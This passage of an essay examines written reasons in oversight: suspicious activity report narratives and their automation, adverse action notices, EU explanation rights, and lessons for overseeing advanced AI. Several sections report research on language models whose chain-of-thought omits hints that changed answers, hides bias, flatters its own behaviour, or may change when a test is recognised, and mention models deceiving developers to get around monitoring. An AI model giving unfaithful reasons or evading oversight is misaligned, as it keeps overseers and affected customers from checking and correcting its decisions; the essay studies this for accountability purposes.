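The new wording separates the reason for the alert from the reason for suspecting the customer, which the template had combined. The template was simple, and the zero revealed its mistake. A language model asked to improve the sentence might have written "The alert rests on several related payments", which reads better but is false. The payments were simulated, so no bank filed Abolfadl's sentence, and one case from one system can't show how common such errors are.

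Abolfadl also found that a good score for explanations can be meaningless. The system uses a fast program that imitates a slower method of finding the payments behind an alert. The two methods' lists of the most important payments overlapped by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the typical case there was only one payment to choose from, so the lists could hardly differ. Abolfadl reported this as a null result. A supervisor who saw only the 0.90 would probably have taken it as evidence that the explanations were reliable.

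Documentation of a model can also go out of date without anyone noticing. When Abolfadl converted a model to another file format, the average score changed by less than one ten-millionth. But the number of alerts rose 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232, because rounding pushed some scores across a very low threshold. If a bank had used the converted model, its records would have accurately described only the original.

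### Filing without an investigation

In 2019 a bank asked the OCC whether it could automate its reports of customers structuring cash deposits. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) allowed software to write the narratives. It also allowed the bank to file a report based on an alert alone, without a manual investigation, under conditions the bank had largely proposed.

The process covered only consumer customers in the United States and a limited set of structuring patterns. The bank would investigate by hand if the customer had been the subject of an earlier SAR, if another kind of alert had come up, or if there had been wires to or from certain high-risk countries at about the same time. An earlier closed alert alone would not trigger an investigation. After filing, the bank would review the case manually if the account had a new alert within 90 days or if law enforcement asked for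 the underlying data. Staff would also check a sample of the filed reports for missing information.

The café would not have qualified, because it is a business. If the owner had instead paid the same cash into her personal account and sent nothing abroad, the software could have reported her without anyone asking about the weddings. Its narrative would have given her name, accounts and employment, how long she had been a customer, and the dates, branches and amounts of the deposits. If a branch employee had raised the alert, the narrative would have included the employee's words.

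The automated narrative has nearly the opposite problem from the one FinCEN called worthless in 2003, which stated that a customer was structuring but gave no facts. It has plenty of facts, but the bank's list of its contents does not include a comparison with similar customers, which FinCEN recommends for explaining why activity is unusual. The bank told the OCC that its existing structuring reports contained the same types of information. If so, its analysts had been writing narratives that a program could fill in from a database. Investigators may still have found those narratives useful, but having a person write them had added little.

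The OCC based its decision on how much judgement each kind of report needs. Before a bank reports a transaction for having no apparent lawful purpose, the regulation requires it to examine the facts and look for a reasonable explanation. To report structuring, a bank only needs reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rules, and a series of deposits just under the threshold may be enough. The OCC noted that a manual investigation could still rebut the suspicion. A market trader who takes in about $9,000 in cash every Saturday may have a good explanation, but under the automated process nobody would hear it before the bank filed the report.

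The bank had asked the OCC to promise to overlook violations while it tried out the system, but the OCC did not do so. The OCC also left FinCEN to decide whether the process met FinCEN's own rules and whether the law would protect the bank from being sued over automated reports. It warned that the process could break the rules on anti-money-laundering programmes if nobody regularly checked that it was designed to produce useful information for law enforcement. The bank's sample checks would not be enough to show this, because a complete report can still be useless to an investigator.

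### How far automation has spread

There is little public evidence on how many banks automate their narratives. The OCC's letter shows that one bank wanted to do so, but not whether it did. Naik and colleagues write that they have put part of their system into live use, but do not name the company. Abolfadl calls automated drafting an emerging practice. FinCEN's published totals do not show how many narratives were written by software.

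Structuring reports would be a large market for such software. They made up about 18% of SAR activity in the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, according to Covington's *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019), a law firm's note to clients. If that share applied to fiscal 2025, about 860,000 of the 4.8 million reports filed would be structuring reports. Far fewer could be automated under the OCC's conditions, which exclude businesses and repeat subjects, and the OCC doesn't supervise most kinds of filer.

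Automation could also increase the number of reports. Suppose a bank's software raises 1,000 structuring alerts a year, and analysts close 300 of them after finding an innocent explanation. If the bank files a report for every alert without analyst review, it sends 1,000 reports instead of 700, and the extra 300 are about people an analyst would have cleared.

Naik and colleagues argue that growing transaction volumes and new types of crime are overwhelming manual drafting, and they present software as the solution. They don't forecast how many reports banks will file once drafting takes less effort. Takáts's theory predicts that they will file more, and investigators could no longer use the effort behind a narrative to help pick out strong reports. The number of reports filed with FinCEN was already rising, but that increase could have many causes.

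### Asking a model why it decided

A bank could go further and let a language model decide whether to report the café. Many current models write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text appeals to auditors because it resembles the notes an analyst makes while still undecided, but it helps them only if it faithfully explains what caused the answer.

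The newest evidence on leading models is mostly discouraging. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what three developers had published by mid-October. Google DeepMind also found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it described the reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be ranked. Davies and Bearman also warn that pressure on a model's stated reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing without changing the model's behaviour.

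No single test is enough, because reasoning can mislead in several ways. Davies and Bearman match each with a test:

| How the reasoning misleads | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and justifies it afterwards | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing the text helps the model reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter the text, and see whether the answers get worse |
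| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether the answers get worse |

In most experiments, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint added. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. A bank could test the café's file the same way, running it once as it stands and once with a note that the relationship manager values this customer. If the model closes the alert only when the note is there, and its reasoning covers only the invoices, the reasoning is unfaithful.

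*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this test that comes close to office work. Gema and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about subjects such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's political or other preferences, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. When an answer followed the user's preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

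Every model recorded that decision less often when the same text came from a tool rather than a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models were also less open when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by no more than 7 percentage points.

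A model investigating the café would receive nearly all its information through tools, including the relationship manager's emails. The 15 models disclosed least under these conditions. The exact rates are uncertain because two other language models judged the reasoning and did not always agree, but both found the same gap.

### From 25% to 90%

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the first cue tests in 2023, showing that hints could change a model's answer even when its reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer to a multiple-choice question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

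*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found a much wider range in how often they acknowledged the hint, from 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, or that a larger model will explain itself better.

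These percentages also depend on how the responses are classified. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. The rates also vary with the kind of hint. In work by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor needs to know when the model relied on a hint, even a correct one, because the next hint may be wrong.

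A model's reasoning and its final answer can also differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model:

| | Final answer mentioned the hint | Final answer left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning left it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, a hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The figures come from a keyword search, so some of the models may have mentioned the hint without stating that they followed it. Still, a bank that kept only such a model's final statement would lose the more informative text. It could instead save the reasoning when the model decides. Abolfadl's system similarly stores its explanations in a log that reveals any later tampering.

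The bank might be unable to obtain the full reasoning. Developers have reason to withhold it, such as the risk that competitors will train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders, but their examples don't include a bank's own auditor.

### True facts that did not settle the matter

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences without planting a hint. They gave seven language models applications for loans, jobs and university places. Another model read a few applications and suggested details that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. Software then produced pairs of applications that differed in one such detail, and the researchers compared the decisions. They counted a detail as a hidden influence if it changed the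 approval rate and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In explaining the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but in explaining the approval, it treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

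An examiner who read either loan file alone would find a correct ratio and a sensible argument. She could discover the problem only by comparing the two. Schauer argues that a stated reason commits the decision-maker to treating similar cases alike. That argument depends on such a comparison, and software can easily produce thousands of matched files. The models Arcuschin and colleagues tested are no longer the newest, and most of the effects they found were only a few percentage points. Many of the other details that influenced the models also appeared in their stated reasons.

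In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part estimated the sum, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

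The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model did it. The model had probably learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations and to do arithmetic separately. Someone who believed the explanation would look for mistakes in carrying, when the model might be more likely to go wrong in estimating the size of the sum. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of good SAR narratives could learn how analysts justify a report without deciding in the way they describe.

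### Reasons that helped readers predict

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a prediction test much like the one proposed earlier for bank narratives. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a patient who differed in only one or two details. It made one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after reading it.

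They measured the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the second model was right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removed 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 30%. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and all 18 models' explanations helped. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests the explanations contained some information about the particular model as well as general medical or business knowledge.

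Mayne and colleagues classed an explanation as highly misleading if it led all five of the models that made predictions to the wrong answer, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations met that definition. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained its choice by a general principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

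These explanations made the models' decisions easier to predict, so they gave readers some understanding in the sense used here. The tasks were much simpler than deciding whether to report a customer, since each gave a short list of facts about a person and allowed only two answers. A bank could run the same test on its own files by changing one or two facts about the café and asking an analyst to predict the model's new decision, with and without the explanation of its original one.

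Stated reasoning may also be more reliable on difficult problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. It also cites evidence that models sometimes continue reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model probably needs to write out the steps to trace money through a dozen accounts. It may not need to do so to recognise structuring in fourteen cash deposits, so its explanation of the simpler case could be less trustworthy.

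Models do much worse when they have to describe their own behaviour in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They compared these predictions with what the models did in nine sets of tests. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means the predictions did not track behaviour and 1 means they tracked it perfectly. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions.

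Questions about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seemed to be describing how AI assistants usually behave rather than using information specific to themselves. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were also flattering, at 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent. The newest models in the study did not do detectably better than the smaller ones.

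This is consistent with the findings of Mayne and colleagues, who asked about a decision the model had just made and tested the answer on a close variation, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts over a wide range of situations. An examiner may therefore learn something by asking a model why it closed the alert on the café, but very little by asking whether it ever favours profitable customers. The best predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's tests had a correlation of 0.53 and came from averaging the measured behaviour of other models, without asking the model anything.

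## Reasons owed to the person affected by a decision

The café's owner knows the most about the cash, but she can't check the report her bank filed about her because she will never see it. If another lender refuses her a $15,000 loan for an oven, though, she has a right to know why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, has required American lenders to give refused applicants their reasons since the 1970s. Congress hoped that this requirement would deter discrimination and let applicants correct lenders who had relied on bad information.

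### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

When a lender refuses a café owner's application for a business loan, it sends her an adverse action notice, which either states the specific reasons for the refusal or tells her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify her. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), contains the detailed requirements from Regulation B and an official commentary. If her café takes in less than $1 million a year, nearly the same rules protect her as protect someone borrowing for personal use.

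The notice must give the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful. If a model for car loans penalises old cars, the lender has to name the age of the car, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

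The commentary specifies which stage of the process the reasons must come from. Suppose a lender scores every application and a loan officer then reviews those that pass. If the score caused the refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the officer refused an applicant who had passed, they must come from what the officer reviewed. Suspicious activity reports have no such rule, so an analyst can write about the café's cash deposits when a new phone caused the alert.

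A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that she had lived at her address too briefly. She may therefore learn which fact hurt her application but not how much it mattered or what the lender would have preferred.

### Choosing reasons from a score

Suppose the lender's scorecard awards points for five factors and requires 200 points to pass, and the café's owner gets 175. The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

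| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 48 | 53 | 5 | 59 | 11 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 25 | 39 | 14 | 38 | 13 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 39 | 9 | 31 | 1 |
| Recent applications for credit | 27 | 30 | 3 | 37 | 10 |
| Years in business | 45 | 41 | −4 | 42 | −3 |
| Total | 175 | 202 | 27 | 207 | 32 |

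If the lender gives two reasons, both methods select her card balances. The first method adds the age of her oldest account, and the second adds her past payments. The commentary accepts both methods, but the first notice would suggest that she needs to wait and the second that she should pay her bills on time.

Both notices would accurately list where she lost points, but neither would show her how to get the loan. If she raised her points on both factors in the first notice to the average for people who just passed, she would have 198 and the lender would still refuse her. If she raised her points on both factors in the second notice to the average for all applicants, she would have 199, which is also too low.

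### Checklists and the CFPB's withdrawn circulars

Regulation B includes sample forms on which lenders can tick common reasons for denying credit, such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". A lender that does so is unlikely to face a complaint, so the forms encourage generic explanations.

A US federal appeals court dealt with this problem in 1983, in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* The finance company GMAC had refused Fischl a car loan, telling him that his credit references were insufficient. The court found that this did not adequately tell him what was wrong, and it criticised GMAC for relying so mechanically on the sample checklist. As the refused applicant, Fischl had a reason to object to a vague phrase that an examiner might have accepted, and the law let him sue. The café's owner has neither the document nor the right to sue her bank for reporting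 her.

Machine-learning models brought the problem back. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, explains that these lenders still had to give specific and precise reasons. In practice, a lender could not lawfully refuse people using a model whose refusals it could not explain.

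In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when none of its reasons was accurate. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, for example, the bureau thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau held that it should withdraw even lawful guidance, and reissue it only if it was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that the bureau had decided its reading of the law was wrong.

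The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, still on its website in August 2026, requires that reasons describe the factors actually scored. A refused applicant can still sue over a vague or false reason. But the bureau has withdrawn its clear warning to lenders that complexity is no excuse, so it may also be less likely to check the reasons they give.

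### Different tools, different reasons

A complex model has no table of points, so lenders use software such as SHAP, which might have explained the café's alert. For a simple scorecard like the one above, SHAP can reproduce the columns of lost points exactly, because it also compares the applicant with an average. The person running it has to choose whose average to use, the same choice that changed the second reason in the example.

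In a complex model, high card balances might matter much more for someone who has recently applied for several loans. The tool then also has to divide the joint effect between the two factors, and there is more than one defensible way to do it.

FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, and the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess examined these tools in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They tested products from seven companies, alongside free software, on models that predicted who would fail to repay. The better tools identified factors that actually affected a model's predictions. But quality varied, and two tools could name different factors for the same refusal. The researchers concluded that lenders could use such tools responsibly if they chose and tested them carefully, and that no one tool was best for every purpose.

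Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found similar conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They applied six explanation methods to several kinds of model and data, including German credit records, and the methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most. The data scientists they surveyed had no principled way to settle such conflicts and often relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb. Both studies are four years old, and the tools have changed since then. But better software can't remove the disagreement entirely, because part of it arises from the methods measuring slightly different things about the same model.

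This gives lenders some freedom to choose reasons that suit them. If one tool attributes a decision to high debt and another attributes it to the applicant's postcode, a lender that wants to avoid accusations of discrimination will prefer the first. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of its two example methods. That standard is hard to apply to a model that doesn't assign separate points to each factor.

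A supervisor could test the reasons a lender gives by taking 1,000 refused applications, changing only the factors named in each notice, and measuring how much the scores rise. She could then change the same number of other factors and compare the results. If the named factors made little more difference than the others, the notices would be a formality, however specific they looked. In January 2025, the CFPB reported that its examiners had directed some lenders to test whether their methods of selecting reasons were accurate.

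### Correcting an error or applying again

People can most easily contest a reason about their own finances when it rests on a factual error. Suppose the notice cites missed payments, but the café's owner has never missed one. If the lender used a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing records, it has to tell her so. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide, explains that she can then ask the bureau within 60 days for a free copy of the report and dispute its contents. She might find that the bureau confused her with someone of the same name. If it corrects the record, she can apply again.

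In a study completed in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, measured how often such corrections succeed. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About a quarter found at least one error that could have affected their credit score. The bureaus changed the reports of about one in five participants. Scores changed for 13% of participants, and about 5% improved enough to move into a better risk category.

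This is the clearest evidence that letting affected people see records about themselves can correct decisions, because nobody else would have recognised many of those errors. The participants had help, however, so the evidence is less encouraging about what people achieve alone. When the commission later contacted 121 participants whose disputes the bureaus had not fully accepted, about 70% still thought something in their report was wrong, and half of those planned to give up.

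The study also tested access to records more than the value of written reasons. The participants had not recently been refused by a lender, and they would have found the same errors without a notice. A notice may prompt someone to check her records and tells her where to start, but she still needs to see the data to get an error corrected.

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (November 2026) pointed out that the rights of an applicant refused credit because of her rental history also depend on how the lender obtained the record. Two applicants could therefore receive the same reason but have different means of correcting it.

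If the facts behind a denial are correct, Regulation B doesn't give an applicant a hearing or require the lender to reconsider. It helps her more when her application is incomplete. The lender can write to say what is missing and set a reasonable deadline, and it must make a decision if she replies in time. If she misses the deadline, the lender can require her to apply again.

Applying again also assumes that the lender's model will stay the same, as Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). If the lender replaces its scorecard during the year the owner spends paying down her cards, good advice may have become useless. They also warned that changing one factor can affect others. Closing a card to look less indebted could reduce her total credit limit and make her remaining balances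 look worse.

There is little published evidence on whether refused applicants understand their notices or act on them. In the closest experiment, reported in 2021, Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman studied more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received reminders that they could view their credit score. Those who received reminders were more likely to view their score and fell behind on payments less often. People can evidently use information about their credit, but these borrowers already had loans and were reminded repeatedly, whereas a refused applicant gets one letter at a discouraging moment.

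A lender could test its notices fairly cheaply. It could show refused applicants three changes they might make, ask which would raise their score most, and compare the answers of those who had read the notice with those of applicants who had not. It could also vary the wording, giving some applicants "length of residence" and others a full sentence about how long they would need to stay.

Contesting decisions can also become an empty routine. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the CFPB received 6.6 million consumer complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. Not all the complaints were about refused loans, and the increase doesn't show how many were justified. But weak complaints, like the excess reports in Takáts's model, make it harder for officials to find the serious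 ones.

Colorado will go further than federal law. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to deny her a loan or a new account, and give her a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

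The Federal Trade Commission's results suggest that showing people the data should help them find factual errors. But a model may use hundreds of items, and a customer who receives all of them could have trouble seeing which ones mattered, so she would also need the short list of reasons.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for several years about whether this required an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

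An Austrian woman, whom the court calls CK, tried to get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, but the agency argued that the details were a trade secret. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

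That explanation must have been wrong, or at least incomplete. The score the agency sent CK showed very good credit, but the phone company had refused her for poor credit. An official who read only the agency's letter might have found it acceptable, but CK knew why the company had turned her down.

The Austrian court hearing CK's case asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included the data about her, the formula, the value the formula assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the agency had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether all this information was true.

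The EU court instead held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, however complex, in a form CK could understand. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. The agency might meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one behind the refusal.

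The European model calls for more than an American notice does. In the example of the oven loan, suppose the scorecard gives up to 55 points for low card balances. The owner has 25, so paying off her cards would add 30 points and bring her total to 205. Under the European model, the lender could tell her that she would have passed with no card debt. A lender can satisfy Regulation B by citing "card balances compared with limits", which shows her only where the problem is.

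This kind of explanation also has weaknesses. Any of several changes might have led to approval, and the lender decides which to mention. A customer can test the explanation by making the change and reapplying, but that may take a year, and the lender might refuse her for a new reason.

An explanation that a customer can understand may be too simple for her to verify. To make verification possible, the expert wanted to give CK the formula and other people's scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead required a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a country can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Austrian law had done so as a general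 rule.

This division of work makes sense because the customer can compare the explanation with her own life, and the regulator can compare it with the model. But the process was so slow that few people would see it through over a phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the agency gave her nothing further. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment because it thought the agency had already done enough. The EU court ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment and sent the case back to Vienna.

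The GDPR right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU court narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA by holding that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

### A right that arrived before the systems it covers

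Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person uses a computer's output. It entitles people affected by these decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system owes the explanation, so a refused borrower would ask the lender, not the software company.

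The Act lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The software that scored the café would therefore probably fall outside the list, although money laundering is not quite the same as fraud.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the right takes effect. The EU then amended the Act shortly before that date. The amending regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendment does not mention it. Since the rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms, the right to an explanation formally applies now.

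Article 86 of the EU AI Act probably gives a refused borrower no right to an explanation yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A borrower could argue that her lender's system is already on the Act's list of high-risk uses and needs no further classification. The lender would reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The lender's reading seems stronger, but the Act does not expressly settle the point.

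The amendment also limits the right after that date, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, while a competitor with a newer and perhaps clearer model would owe one. The first lender's customers could still use the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

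### What the affected person can improve

These cases support contestability most strongly where the reason involves a fact the person knows. People found errors in their credit reports, Fischl recognised an uninformative phrase, and CK exposed a contradiction between her score and her refusal. Each had information the organisation's reviewers lacked and a motive to use it.

A refused applicant is much less able to judge how a model weighed the facts, because she sees only her own case. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, the rejected applicant would have received a correct debt-to-income ratio as the reason and could not have known that the model had treated the same ratio as acceptable in a matching file. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS. A notice that gave rental history as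 the reason could be accurate without revealing which people the lender excluded by using it.

Supervisors therefore need to compare many decisions even where every applicant receives reasons. They could also use the notices as data. If a lender gives 80% of refused applicants the same two reasons, either its applicants have very similar problems or the reasons have become boilerplate. Supervisors could find out which by changing the named factors in the model, as in the test above.

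Anti-money-laundering rules can't simply copy the adverse action notice, because telling a launderer what would have avoided an alert would help him avoid the next one. But a partial substitute could follow the European arrangement for trade secrets. An independent official could read a sample of suspicious activity reports, check them against identity records and documents customers had already given the bank, and correct mistakes without revealing that any report existed. The official would notice if a bank had confused two wholesalers with the same name, but still couldn't ask the café's owner about the weddings.

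## How far the banking experience applies to advanced AI

Like the café's bank, a company that develops advanced AI knows far more than its overseers, who rely heavily on what it chooses to write down. Banking's record with written reasons is a useful guide to AI only if the two share other problems, and only where an AI system's reasons are as hard to check as a bank's.

### Problems that AI developers share with banks

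The worst failures are rare in both fields. Few banks leave most of their payments unmonitored, as TD Bank did. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, addresses even rarer events. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An overseer can't wait for enough of these incidents to learn which developers' explanations were sound.

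Developers also get little feedback on the judgments that matter most. A developer soon finds out whether its model writes working software, but it may never learn whether it was right to judge that the model could not help anyone build a biological weapon. Similarly, a bank rarely learns whether a customer it reported was a criminal. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the AI incident reports it receives, but the summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so a developer won't learn from it whether its own assessments were correct.

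Banks and developers can both break the law by failing to report, but not by reporting too much. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Takáts's theory would predict many weak reports. However, the law covers few developers and defines incidents narrowly, so officials can probably read every report, which nobody could do with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports.

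Under-reporting seems a more likely problem. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts as an incident only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer first judges whether an event qualifies, and SB 53 does not require it to record why one fell short. The same gap exists when American banks close alerts. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

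### What an examiner can do with a model but not with a bank

If a model's explanation for closing an alert cites the café owner's invoices, an examiner could delete them from the file, run the model again and see whether it still closes the alert, and could repeat this test on thousands of files. An analyst who has read the invoices can't decide the case again as though she had never seen them. A model's false explanations are therefore much easier to expose than an analyst's false narratives, which is the best reason to expect a duty to give reasons to work better for AI than it has for banks.

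The examiner would have to run each version several times. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations* that large language models choose words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. If the model reports the café in nine runs out of ten without the invoices and seven out of ten with them, the difference could easily be due to chance. A model might also behave differently if it recognised a test, so the altered files should look like ordinary ones.

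Researchers can also look inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, traced how a model added two numbers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say such methods trace only part of the path from a question to an answer. An overseer also needs access to the model to use them, and a rule requiring written reasons does not give her that access.

A bank's analysts have different habits, so testing one reveals little about the others. Copies of an AI model with the same instructions and tools share the same faults, so one set of tests covers them all, but any fault the tests miss will affect every bank that uses the model.

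When an AI system explains its own decisions, a long, careful explanation no longer shows that anyone made an effort. Developers can also train models to write whatever reviewers like to read. On the other hand, American supervisors stopped expecting notes on closed alerts partly to save analysts' time, but a model could write a reason for every closure at almost no cost. Auditors could choose which of these reasons to read, though they would read very few.

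No staff could read the reasons for a million decisions a day, but having that many would help an overseer find out which stated grounds tend to accompany mistakes, using the kind of analysis that Goel and colleagues did with New York's police stops. Somebody would have to record how enough of the decisions turned out.

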